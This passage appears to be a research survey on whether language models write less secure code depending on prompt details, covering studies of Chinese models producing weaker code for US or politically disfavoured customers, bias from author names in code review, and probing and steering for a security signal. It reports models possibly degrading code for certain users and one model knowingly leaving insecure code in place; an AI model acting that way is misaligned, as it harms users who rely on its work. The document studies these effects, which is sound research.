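Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the effect as part of a research training programme. They made four attempts, the first three on tasks of their own or from other collections:

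- They ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, and had a model judge score the programs from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the scores with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection.
- They tested whether the triggers made DeepSeek worse at programming in general, using competition problems and repairs to existing software.
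- They ran the two triggers and a control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark by Meta and CrowdStrike that checks code with static analysis.

None of these attempts showed a noticeable difference. In the third attempt, the model kept solving the problems even when the prompt said the company promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the prompt also linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

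The first attempt was too small to refute CrowdStrike's result. With 100 programs per prompt, an experiment would detect a rise in the vulnerability rate from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. It would need about 415 programs per prompt to detect that rise 80% of the time. Kroiz and Singh also had an 85% vulnerability rate with the control prompt, which left little room for an increase. If the trigger multiplied the odds of a vulnerable program by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's result, the rate would rise to only 90%.

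The CyberSecEval test is more informative. If each prompt had all 282 samples and the rates were like CrowdStrike's, the test would detect the rise about 64% of the time. But static analysis may miss the kinds of flaws CrowdStrike's judge noticed, such as a login page that protects nothing.

Kroiz and Singh were cautious about what their failure meant, noting that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that they had no background in security. A reader who went through their data agreed that DeepSeek's code was very insecure without any trigger, and thought the triggers might make it slightly worse.

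Results may also depend on which copy of the model is used. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable version directly. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China deviated from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. If something about the hosting can remove the political slant, it might also remove an effect on code, so a replication should use the same copy as the original.

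### Newer Chinese models

No published experiment repeats CrowdStrike's full design on a newer model. The closest is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, which tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Its system prompts followed CrowdStrike's form, with 27 additions, including a financial institution based in Tibet and a Falun Gong organisation.

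Booz Allen measured how the vulnerability score changed when the prompt said that the code was for a US federal agency. The score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It stayed the same for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude. Booz Allen published no such figures for Tibet or the Falun Gong, so its results neither confirm nor contradict CrowdStrike's.

These changes are also hard to interpret by themselves. They are relative, like CrowdStrike's "almost 50%", and they apply to a combined score, not to the share of vulnerable programs. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 additions, that would be seven or eight programs for each pair. Booz Allen repeated the key tests up to 15 times but gives no margins of error.

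The tests used only eight tasks, and small sets of prompts can mislead. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared how often 46 models refused prompts on topics sensitive in China and matched prompts on other topics. With eight prompts of each kind, the gap in refusal rates was 88 percentage points for Kimi K2 and 75 for a version of DeepSeek V3. With 32 of each kind, the gaps were 9 and −3. The paper did not measure security, but its results show that a model's apparent reaction to a political topic can depend on a few prompts.

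Outside experts disagreed about Booz Allen's results. In Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the company had not published enough evidence to support its causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was "probably not that large in practice". Heim, like CrowdStrike, suspected the difference was a side effect of political training, and considered deliberate sabotage implausible. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, although it recommends banning Chinese models from US government work.

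Kimi K2.5 doesn't fit the political explanation well. Like the other Chinese models, it refused politically sensitive tasks, but its code got no worse for the federal agency. Political training therefore doesn't always lower the quality of code for an American customer.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports a better-matched comparison by the AI security company Hirundo. Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application "for a US defense contractor" than "for a Chinese defense contractor". The prompts differ only in the country named. The 19% is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to about 24% or from 60% to about 71%. Applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were also 28% more likely to let any user read other people's secrets.

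Hirundo then altered the model to remove what it calls its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the political explanation. But changing a model's weights can affect more than its politics, and if Hirundo chose these gaps because they were large, they would probably have shrunk in a second measurement even if the model had not been altered. Hirundo also sells such alterations, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

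Two companies have found that Qwen3-Coder writes less secure code for American government or defence customers, so it is fairly plausible that the effect is real for this model. The size of the effect is still unclear, and results for Qwen3-Coder are weak evidence about Kimi or DeepSeek.

Few programmers would tell a model that they work for a particular government, but a coding agent might find out from the project's files. As Heim pointed out to Fox News, files in an existing project often begin with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns the project.

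### The programmer's nationality, gender and experience

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, described the programmer instead of the customer. They told the models "You are assisting a developer with this background" and gave a nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), a gender (woman, man or non-binary) and a level of experience (one year or seven). They compared the 18 resulting descriptions with a neutral prompt. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B the same 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench under all 19 conditions and collected more than 35,000 programs.

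The descriptions clearly affected the models' responses. About two-thirds of Gemini's responses contained a greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste". Its code also scored lower on a measure of maintainability, especially for junior programmers.

The security results showed no systematic pattern. Bandit raised 40 warnings, all low-severity, in Gemini's 20,045 programs and 916 warnings, 908 of them low-severity, in GPT-OSS's 16,117. Of the 916, the neutral prompt accounted for 48 and each of the other conditions for between 34 and 71.

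This experiment was very unlikely to find a security effect. A LiveCodeBench problem typically asks for a program that reads some numbers and prints an answer. There is no database to inject commands into, no password to store and no web page to protect, so there is no choice between a secure and a vulnerable way to write the program. Bandit's low-severity warnings include ones for Python's `assert` statement and its ordinary random number generator, which are harmless in a puzzle. Gemini's programs averaged about two warnings per condition, so even a doubling would have been indistinguishable from chance.

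GPT-OSS's code produced enough warnings to compare conditions, but Gupta and colleagues report no statistical test. If the warnings were independent and all conditions had the same rate, one of the 19 would reach 71 warnings only about 2% of the time, which would suggest an effect. But the warnings are not independent, because one program can contain several and the same problem can trigger a warning under many conditions. Nobody has properly tested whether a programmer's background affects the security of generated code. CWEval's tasks, which were designed to test security, would be a better choice for such a test.

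The study's results on working code also need careful interpretation. Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and an average of 66.0% with the descriptions, and only one of the 18 drops was significant after correction. GPT-OSS's score rose with every description, from 36.7% to an average of 41.2%, but most of this increase reflects how many answers hit a length limit, which the published percentages count as failures. This happened to 275 answers with the neutral prompt and an average of 203 with the other prompts. Among complete answers, GPT-OSS solved about 50% with the neutral prompt and 51% with the descriptions.

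### Author names when a model judges code

Describing the code's author has its clearest effect in a different task, where the model judges whether existing code is vulnerable. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts, changing only the sentence that said who had written the code.

One pair of descriptions contrasted a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, with a newly hired junior developer. The other contrasted a long-time contributor known for making code faster with a first-time contributor whose earlier work had been rejected as inefficient. The table shows how many percentage points more of the vulnerable functions each model caught when the code was attributed to the less impressive author.

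| Model | Junior developer vs security engineer | First-time vs long-time contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.6 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 0.0 |

The five open models flagged code as flawed far more often when it was attributed to the less impressive author, even when the author's reputation had nothing to do with security. False alarms about harmless code rose by nearly as much as correct detections, so the models didn't get better at finding flaws. In the first comparison, most of the gap came from flagging too little of the security engineer's code, since the models treated the junior developer's code about the same as code with no named author.

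The three closed models were affected much less. Claude's verdicts on the vulnerable functions still changed in 27 cases in the first comparison, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain it, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.2.

These results concern how models judge code, so they aren't good evidence for the popular claim that Copilot writes more secure code when an author line names an expert. A model could easily overlook flaws in code attributed to an expert without imitating the expert and writing fewer flaws itself, or the reverse.

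The results matter for experiments on writing that use a model judge, because the judge might grade identical programs more harshly for one customer than for another. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its judge saw the system prompt, but the generated code can reveal the customer anyway. The website for the Uyghur group was titled "Uyghurs Unchained". The 85 human grades are too few to rule this problem out, at less than one program for each of the 121 combinations. Researchers could avoid it by removing names from the programs before the judge reads them, or by attacking the running programs instead of using a judge.

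## Why surface details matter and how models represent security

A typing error, a reworded sentence or a customer's name can change whether a model's program is vulnerable, although none of them changes what would make the program secure. One might conclude that the model doesn't understand security at all. In steps, the argument goes:

1. If a model represented whether code is secure, and wrote code according to that representation, it would ignore edits that have no bearing on security.
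2. Models don't ignore such edits.
3. So they either lack a representation of security or don't rely on it when they write.

A model represents security in this sense only if its activations (the long lists of numbers it computes internally for each token) differ systematically between secure and vulnerable code.

Premise 2 holds for only some tasks. For many others, few or no edits change whether the code is judged secure. Rewording whole prompts also barely changes the average vulnerability rate.

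Premise 1 is more doubtful, because a model can represent security and rely on that representation but still be fragile. For example, a model might distinguish secure code from vulnerable code perfectly and use this ability to match the standard of the file it is continuing. It would then write sloppy code in a sloppy file because it relies on its representation. Another model might give secure code only a slightly higher probability than vulnerable code, because the vulnerable version is shorter or more common. Almost any change to the prompt could then make the vulnerable version more likely.

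The conclusion also lumps together three possibilities that call for different remedies:

- The representation is absent. The model can't recognise the flaw under any circumstances, and only more training would help.
- The representation is present but weak. The model recognises the flaw some of the time, or only when it has a secure version for comparison.
- The representation is present but not used. The model recognises the flaw in a review and writes it anyway.

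### Flaws that models recognise in their own code

Lack of knowledge is easy to rule out as the reason models write common security flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked each model to review the security of programs it had written and that a theorem prover had shown to be flawed. The models flagged 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable (79%). Interpreting this figure also requires the share of secure programs that the same models flag, because a model that called every program vulnerable would score 100%.

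Models sometimes label code as insecure while writing it. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a model wrote insecure code and added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" instead of fixing it. Models can often write the fix, too. *SecReason* (2026) describes a method that identifies the flaw while a reasoning model is still drafting, so that the model can repair the code before delivering it.

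So at least part of the problem is that models don't apply what they can recognise. This doesn't explain why a meaningless edit should affect whether they apply it. The two main possible explanations are imitation and near-ties.

### Imitation

A model trained to predict the next token may continue careless text with careless code. This idea comes from an experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, the family of models behind the first Copilot.

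The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 short Python problems. The bugs were common ones, such as a loop that stops one step early, and the code often ran without errors but gave wrong answers. The researchers then tested Codex on 158 problems at a temperature of 0.2. Some prompts began with three other problems and their correct solutions, some began with three other problems and buggy solutions, and some had no examples.

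Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, so a lack of ability can't explain the result. The gap grew with the size of the model, and an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The researchers expected insecure code to lead to more insecure code in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

They also considered whether the model performs worse after buggy code simply because such code is unusual. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the training data came from GitHub, which contains a lot of poor code. The effect also grows with model size, which fits imitation better, since a larger model should be better at identifying the kind of text it is continuing.

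It is a big step from this experiment to typing errors, though. Three complete buggy functions give strong evidence about the quality of a file, and one misspelt word gives very little. To see how much this matters, imagine that careless authors write a vulnerable program for some task 50% of the time and careful authors 20% of the time. A model that imitates perfectly produces vulnerable code at the rate

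P(careless) × 0.5 + P(careful) × 0.2.

If a typing error raises the probability that the author is careless from 0.3 to 0.4, the vulnerability rate rises from 29% to 32%, so a single error would have only a small effect even on a perfect imitator.

Codex also had much less training as an assistant than current models. The buggy examples in the Codex experiment made its output worse even though they came from other problems, whereas the agents that Sun and colleagues tested hardly reacted to nearby flaws that couldn't occur in their own task. Later training may have weakened the tendency to imitate flawed code in general but not the tendency to copy specific patterns, although an error like stopping a loop too early can also carry over from one problem to another.

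### Near-ties

The other explanation does not require any link between the edit and code quality. Suppose that at some point in a program, the model gives the safe continuation probability *p* and the vulnerable one probability 1 − *p*. The model's internal computations raise or lower the log-odds of the safe continuation, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and any edit to the prompt changes those computations slightly.

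If *p* is 0.52 and an edit lowers the log-odds by 0.2, the log-odds fall from 0.08 to −0.12, and *p* falls to 1/(1 + *e*^0.12), or 0.47. At temperature zero, the program changes from secure to vulnerable. At temperature 1, the vulnerability rate rises from 48% to 53%.

If *p* starts at 0.98, the log-odds fall from 3.89 to 3.69 and *p* falls to 0.976. The output at temperature zero stays the same, and the vulnerability rate rises by less than half a percentage point. In general, a small fall δ in the log-odds lowers *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, which is largest when *p* is 0.5. An edit would have to lower the log-odds by 3.9 to flip the output, about twenty times the 0.2 drop in this example.

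The tie doesn't have to concern security. In the example with the tar archive, DeepSeek-Coder's original function began with `try:`. With the typing error, it began by checking that the archive exists. The two programs differed from the first word of the body, before either could deal with the file names inside the archive. The model may have been close to a tie between two harmless openings, and the loss of the security check may have been a side effect.

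### Which results fit which cause

| | Imitation | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sloppy-looking edits do harm | Either direction, however the edit looks |
| Tasks affected | Any task on which careful and careless authors differ | Tasks on which the model is close to a tie |
| Over many programs | A shift in the vulnerability rate | Many flips at temperature zero, little shift |

The effects of single-character edits are mostly consistent with near-ties between secure and insecure code. Some edits made the code safer, and the effect usually depended on the exact replacement. Imitation can't easily explain that dependence, because one random letter looks about as careless as another in the same place.

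The stable averages after rewording also fit near-ties, but they are little evidence for or against imitation, because a fluent paraphrase doesn't suggest that the author is careless. The misspelt Copilot prompt is a better test. It led to more vulnerable programs than the control, as we would expect from imitation, but chance could explain the difference. The best support for imitation comes from the effect of nearby vulnerable code, which is much stronger evidence about the rest of the file than any superficial feature. If models have learned associations with named groups, those would also produce shifts in one direction.

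A better-controlled experiment would compare misspellings with correct but unusual synonyms that disturb the model's probabilities about equally. If imitation explains the effect, only the misspellings should raise the vulnerability rate over many tasks. If near-ties explain it, both should flip some outputs between secure and insecure code, but neither should change the overall rate much.

Near-ties between secure and insecure code can't be the main reason for vulnerable code in general. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) tested 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks. For 86% of the programs that worked but were insecure, the same model's other programs for the same task were all insecure too. If each program were equally likely to be secure or insecure, five others would all be insecure only 3% of the time. A low temperature makes a model's programs more alike, but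 not by enough to explain this result, since a temperature of 0.2 raises a probability of 0.52 to only 0.60.

So most insecure programs come from tasks on which the model writes the flaw nearly every time, and a small nudge wouldn't change that. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder passed a user's input to Python's `eval`, which runs any code it receives. The model's uncertainty peaked several lines before the flaw, at a list of forbidden words. Some of the 86% may arise because security tests can enforce requirements that the prompt never states, as Rahman and colleagues note.

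The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the model explained 6%. The best models still did far better than open models, whose working programs were insecure 24% to 60% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5. At a rate of 6%, Claude could be equally likely to write secure and insecure code on no more than about 12% of the tasks, so there are fewer programs whose security a superficial edit could change.

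### Reading the verdict from the prompt

Sternfeld and colleagues used probes to look for signs of the upcoming verdict inside their three models. Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

Researchers usually evaluate such a probe by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

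The probes used the activations at the last token of the edited prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the program would both work and be secure. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and task, using 80% of the edited prompts for training and the rest for testing. They left out tasks on which too few edits changed the verdict.

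The average AUC was about 0.70 for each model, but it varied a lot between flaws. The researchers sorted the remaining 18 kinds of task into two groups of nine:

- In the input-handling group, the usual fix adds a check or a conversion between untrusted input and a dangerous operation. The mean AUC was 0.753, with 0.830 for command injection and 0.780 for SQL injection.
- In the secure-defaults group, the usual fix changes one setting, such as an algorithm or a key size. The mean AUC was 0.674, with 0.588 for signature verification.

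The input-handling task had the higher AUC in 68 of the 81 possible pairs with one task from each group (*p* = 0.009). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines a function's structure, including whether it will contain a check, before it starts writing, but chooses individual parameters only when it reaches them.

The two biggest outliers fit this reading. AES encryption is in the secure-defaults group but scored 0.761, and its fix takes several statements. XPath injection is in the input-handling group but scored only 0.640, and its fix is a local change to a query. However, the researchers sorted the tasks by hand and explained the outliers after seeing the scores. To test the explanation properly, they propose training probes on activations taken while the model is writing. If they are right, these probes should do better on the secure defaults and about the same on input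 handling.

Much of the signal may not concern security. A program also fails the combined target if it doesn't work, and probes that predicted only whether a program would work scored nearly the same as those for the combined target (0.731 and 0.675 for the two groups). Predicting security only among working programs would be more informative.

The way the data is split could also inflate the probes' scores. Different edits to the same word can appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe might learn that damage to a worked example is associated with failure, without detecting anything about the model's plans. Keeping all edits to the same prompt position in one set would prevent this.

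A low AUC shows only that a simple classifier can't predict the model's choice from one layer at one token. It doesn't prove that the choice is still open, because at temperature zero the prompt already determines the entire program, apart from rounding noise.

### A direction for security

Even an excellent probe shows only that information is in the activations, and later layers may not use it. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a comment uses British or American spelling, but that wouldn't show that the spelling influences the SQL query below it. To show influence, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Steering does this by adding a chosen direction to the activations.

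In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of six open models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, that corresponds to security. They showed each model a secure and a vulnerable version of the same code, labelled A and B in random order, and recorded the activations for each answer. The direction *v* is the average activation for the secure answers minus the average for the vulnerable ones. About 50 pairs were enough for a stable result. The directions for Python and C++ were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 (1 means the same direction).

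The researchers then measured how closely the activations for each token of generated code pointed along *v*. In their illustration, the activations for a password function that used the outdated MD5 algorithm pointed away from security, and those for a safe version pointed towards it. They conclude that models are often "aware" of a flaw while they write it. But the activations for the token `md5` exist only once that token is in the text, so the model could be recognizing the flaw just after choosing it. A signal that appeared before the flaw would be stronger evidence.

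The steering test added *v* to one layer's activations at every token, or subtracted it from them. It used CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts with functional tests, and static analysers checked security. The table gives percentages of all programs, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Working: unsteered | Working: *v* added | Working and secure: *v* subtracted | Working and secure: unsteered | Working and secure: *v* added |
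|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral | 73.2 | 76.5 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 | 84.4 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| CodeLlama | 68.1 | 65.7 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

Adding *v* raised the secure-and-functional rate in every model by 0.9 to 7.5 points, mostly without breaking programs, though the smallest gain, for StarCoder2, is within the margin of error. Subtracting *v* clearly lowered the rate in Mistral, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2, as expected if the direction matters for security, but made little difference in Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama.

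Wendlinger and colleagues tested four of the models on CWEval and found gains of 1.1 to 3.3 points. Stronger steering of Llama 3.1 in either direction broke more programs, while the security rate measured by static analysers went up. As with the models Tessa and colleagues tested, security scores alone would not have revealed the broken programs.

The direction has some influence on the code, but most of the insecure programs stayed insecure. A single direction for security therefore explains at best a small part of what these models write.

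Changing a model's weights can have a larger effect. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, trained one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code, then combined the resulting weight changes. This raised the secure-and-functional rate on CodeGuard+ by 2.1 to 36.0 points across six models. But the copies learned from 803 pairs of programs, so some of the improvement may come from new knowledge. Steering the activations of an unchanged model gives better evidence of what the model already knew about security.

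### Where probes point and what drives the code

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tested directly whether probes find the parts of a model that matter. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and five kinds of flaw in Python code. They used 9,342 pairs of secure and vulnerable programs, sampled from the model itself and checked with CodeQL.

Probes on whole layers distinguished the two kinds of program with 71% to 87% accuracy. The researchers then examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. For each flaw, they ranked the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B by how well a probe on each head could predict security, and selected the top 256.

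To find out which of these heads influence the code, they switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero. They then measured how much the model's relative preference for the secure program changed. If *L*(*r*) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to program *r*, the effect of a head is the change in

*L*(secure program) − *L*(vulnerable program).

The probe's ranking of heads did not predict this effect. The correlation between the two was between −0.07 and 0.02 for every flaw, and the most influential head ranked between about 65th and 250th.

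This result clearly shows that decoding a property from a model doesn't establish whether or where the model uses it. However, switching off a head is a blunt intervention, because another head may take over its function. The experiment also didn't test heads outside the top 256.

Yan and Yao next compared steering at different places. The figures below are averages over the five flaws, calculated from their published results. CodeQL determined the vulnerability rate and GPT-4.1 judged whether a program was correct. The combined score is the correctness rate times the share of programs that aren't vulnerable.

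| Steering | Vulnerable | Correct | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 57.7% | 32.3 |
| One whole layer | 28.9% | 59.5% | 43.6 |
| Heads with the best probes | 33.1% | 63.7% | 42.2 |
| Heads with the largest effect | 21.1% | 51.6% | 42.2 |
| Heads with the largest effect, plus a correctness direction | 15.8% | 65.2% | 57.9 |

Steering the heads that the causal test identified as influential lowered the vulnerability rate by about 21 points, compared with 9 for the heads selected using probes. But it also produced more incorrect programs, and the two methods tied on the combined score. The causal test therefore found heads with a greater effect on security, but steering them alone did not produce more usable code.

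The best method added a second direction, which the researchers derived from correct and incorrect programs that were all secure. Its results varied widely between types of vulnerability. For unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), where loading a stored object can run an attacker's code, the vulnerability rate fell from 64.7% to zero and correctness rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. For path traversal, the vulnerability rate fell by only 3 points, and correctness fell by 11.5 points.

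The researchers chose the best settings for each flaw using the same 51 to 70 tasks on which they report results, so the table overstates how well every form of steering works. With settings chosen on separate data, the combined method still beat the unsteered model on four of the five flaws. It also improved the combined score for all five in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

### Better at comparing than at judging

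A security signal can also exist but be hard for a probe to find. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino et al., 2026) studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on C code. Its main dataset contains 1,618 functions from real projects, each before and after a vulnerability was fixed.

They calculated an average direction from repaired to vulnerable code, much as Wendlinger and colleagues did, and tested it on new pairs. In 87% to 88% of these pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along the direction than the repaired one. But when a probe classified a single program without its counterpart, the AUC peaked at 0.648, and a small neural network did no better.

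These results are compatible because programs differ in many ways that affect the same score. Suppose every vulnerable version scores 1 point higher than its repaired version, while scores vary between programs with a standard deviation of 10. Comparing the two versions of a program then always identifies the vulnerable one, but the AUC for scoring programs in isolation is only about 0.53.

The same reasoning may explain why the separation looked much cleaner in March. Wendlinger and colleagues had put both versions in the prompt, so the model could compare them. Yan and Yao's probes had a different advantage, since each dealt with a single kind of flaw in one model's own Python code.

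This is the best evidence that models represent security, but only weakly, at least when they judge a piece of code in isolation. The weakness may matter less when they write code, because choosing between a question mark and a quotation mark is also a comparison. Melo and colleagues didn't steer their models, so they can't say whether the direction influences what the models write.

The direction may not be entirely about security, either. Every pair consists of code before and after an edit, so the direction could partly reflect how edited code generally looks. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that checking it would take similar pairs from ordinary clean-up work, which are scarce for C. They did rule out code length as a simple alternative explanation, since removing its effect left the probes' scores almost unchanged.

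### Linking the signal to the edit

None of this work shows how a typing error affects a model's representation of security. To test this directly, a researcher could take the prompts that Sternfeld and colleagues found to be sensitive and measure the model's activation along the security direction with and without the error. The researcher would then leave the error in the prompt and steer the activation back to its error-free value. If this restored the missing check, and steering along a random direction by the same amount did not, the error must have acted at least partly through the security signal.

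If the check was still missing, the typo probably affected something else, such as which of two harmless openings the model chose in the tar example. The model could then have a good representation of security that the typo didn't affect.

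## What a published vulnerability rate measures

If a typing error or a new phrasing can change whether a program is secure, it can also change published vulnerability rates. A figure such as "40% of generated programs are vulnerable" depends on the model, but also on which tasks the researchers chose, how they worded them, which programs the model happened to write, which version of the model they used and how they checked the code. Wording usually has one of the smaller effects on an average, though it can change which of two models with similar rates appears more secure.

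### Where the 40% comes from

Pearce and colleagues arrived at about 40% by pooling three experiments with Copilot:

| Experiment | Prompts | Valid programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 common weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| One SQL task in 17 versions | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware designs in the language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

The paper's 54 prompts in C and Python were written so that a naive but working answer could contain the flaw. This makes sense when looking for flaws, since a prompt that carries no risk can't reveal any. But the 40% vulnerability rate therefore describes only Copilot's answers to risky requests, and the paper doesn't estimate how many of a programmer's ordinary requests are risky.

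Even among risky tasks, the vulnerability rate for each task ranged from 0% to 100%. All 21 C programs that list the contents of a directory chosen by the user were vulnerable, and none of the 18 Python programs that redirect web requests for `example.com` were. A different selection of tasks could easily have given an overall rate of 30% or 60%.

Pooling also gives one task a lot of weight. About a quarter of the 1,689 programs answer the same SQL task, because Pearce and colleagues used it to test the effect of small edits. This made little difference in practice, since the rate without those programs is 42%. But the pooled rate would have been 56% if Copilot had written the flaw every time in that task, and 32% if it had never written it.

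### How much each choice contributes

Suppose a benchmark has *T* tasks, *W* wordings of each task and *n* programs for each wording. Every wording has its own probability *p* that the model writes a vulnerable program. The variance of the benchmark's average rate is then

*s*²/*T* + *w*²/(*TW*) + *m*/(*TWn*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the rates of different tasks, *w* is the standard deviation between wordings of the same task, and *m* is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures the randomness of the model's output. The formula treats the tasks and wordings as random draws from larger collections and assumes that the wording effects in different tasks are independent.

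The standard error is the square root of the variance. About 95% of repeats would fall within two standard errors of the value they estimate.

Here is an invented example. A benchmark has 50 tasks, one wording of each and five programs per wording. The mean rate is 0.4, *s* is 0.35 and *w* is 0.15. Then *m* is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.35² − 0.15² = 0.095, and the three terms are 0.00245, 0.00045 and 0.00038. Which terms matter depends on what a second team would change:

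| What the second team changes | Terms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random sample of programs | Third | 1.9 points |
| The programs and the wording | Second and third | 2.9 points |
| The programs, the wording and the tasks | All three | 5.7 points |

So a second team that rewords the same 50 tasks should expect to measure a rate fairly close to the underlying rate for those tasks. If the team instead writes 50 new tasks of the same kind, its measured rate could easily be 10 percentage points away from the rate for such tasks in general.

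The same 250 programs could be divided differently among tasks and wordings. Using five wordings per task, with one program for each, would lower the standard error for the same tasks from 2.9 to 2.2 points, but for new tasks only from 5.7 to 5.4. Writing 250 different tasks and generating one program for each would lower the error for new tasks to 3.1 points. Adding wordings therefore helps show how much the results on particular tasks depend on wording, but does little to make an estimate of the general rate more precise.

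At temperature zero, *p* is always 0 or 1 and the third term disappears. But small edits flip more verdicts at temperature zero, so *w* grows and the benchmark doesn't become more precise.

Real data show a similar amount of variation between tasks. The vulnerability rates for Pearce and colleagues' 54 C and Python prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.30, so their average has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or closer to 5 after accounting for the fact that three prompts share each weakness. Treating the 1,084 programs as independent would give a standard error of only 1.5 points and a margin of error about a third of the right size.

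The best figures on the effect of wording come from Wang and colleagues, who ran three wordings of every task. Within each family of weaknesses, the standard deviation of the three vulnerability rates was between 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points, and typically about 1.2. Some of that variation is due to chance. But each rate is an average over 15 to 25 tasks and ten models, so wording could have an effect several times larger on a single model and task.

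### Effects that do not average out

The effects of wording mostly cancel out across tasks, except for those of features that every prompt shares. A system prompt or comment template that raises the vulnerability rate by 3 points does so whether the benchmark has 50 tasks or 5,000. This adds a fourth term to the formula, the variance between possible templates, which isn't divided by anything. If templates differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the 250-task design rises from 3.1 points to 4.3, and adding tasks could not bring it below 3.

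Variation between tasks doesn't reveal the effect of the prompt template when every task uses the same one. Researchers would have to run the benchmark with several templates to detect it. Most use only one, so even a confidence interval that correctly accounts for differences between tasks may be too narrow.

### Three ways to repeat a study

A second team can run the same prompts on the same version of the model with the same security check to test whether the original result was due to chance or a mistake. It can run the same prompts on a newer model to test whether the finding is still current, though a different result wouldn't mean the original was wrong. It can also write new prompts to test whether the conclusion holds beyond the original wording and tasks.

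Results from commercial models are difficult to reproduce exactly. For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that used OpenAI's models and had published their materials, drawing on two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of the 18 studies that seemed suitable, they could run only five. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, and only two seemed partially reproducible. They point to incomplete materials and to companies updating models without documenting the changes.

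The best-known repeat of the Copilot study mixes several kinds of change. In 2023, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, gave a newer Copilot the 29 Python tasks from the main experiment. They report that the vulnerability rate fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. (The original Python rate was in fact 38.4%. Their table lists 1 vulnerable program out of 22 for one task where the original has 11 out of 21.)

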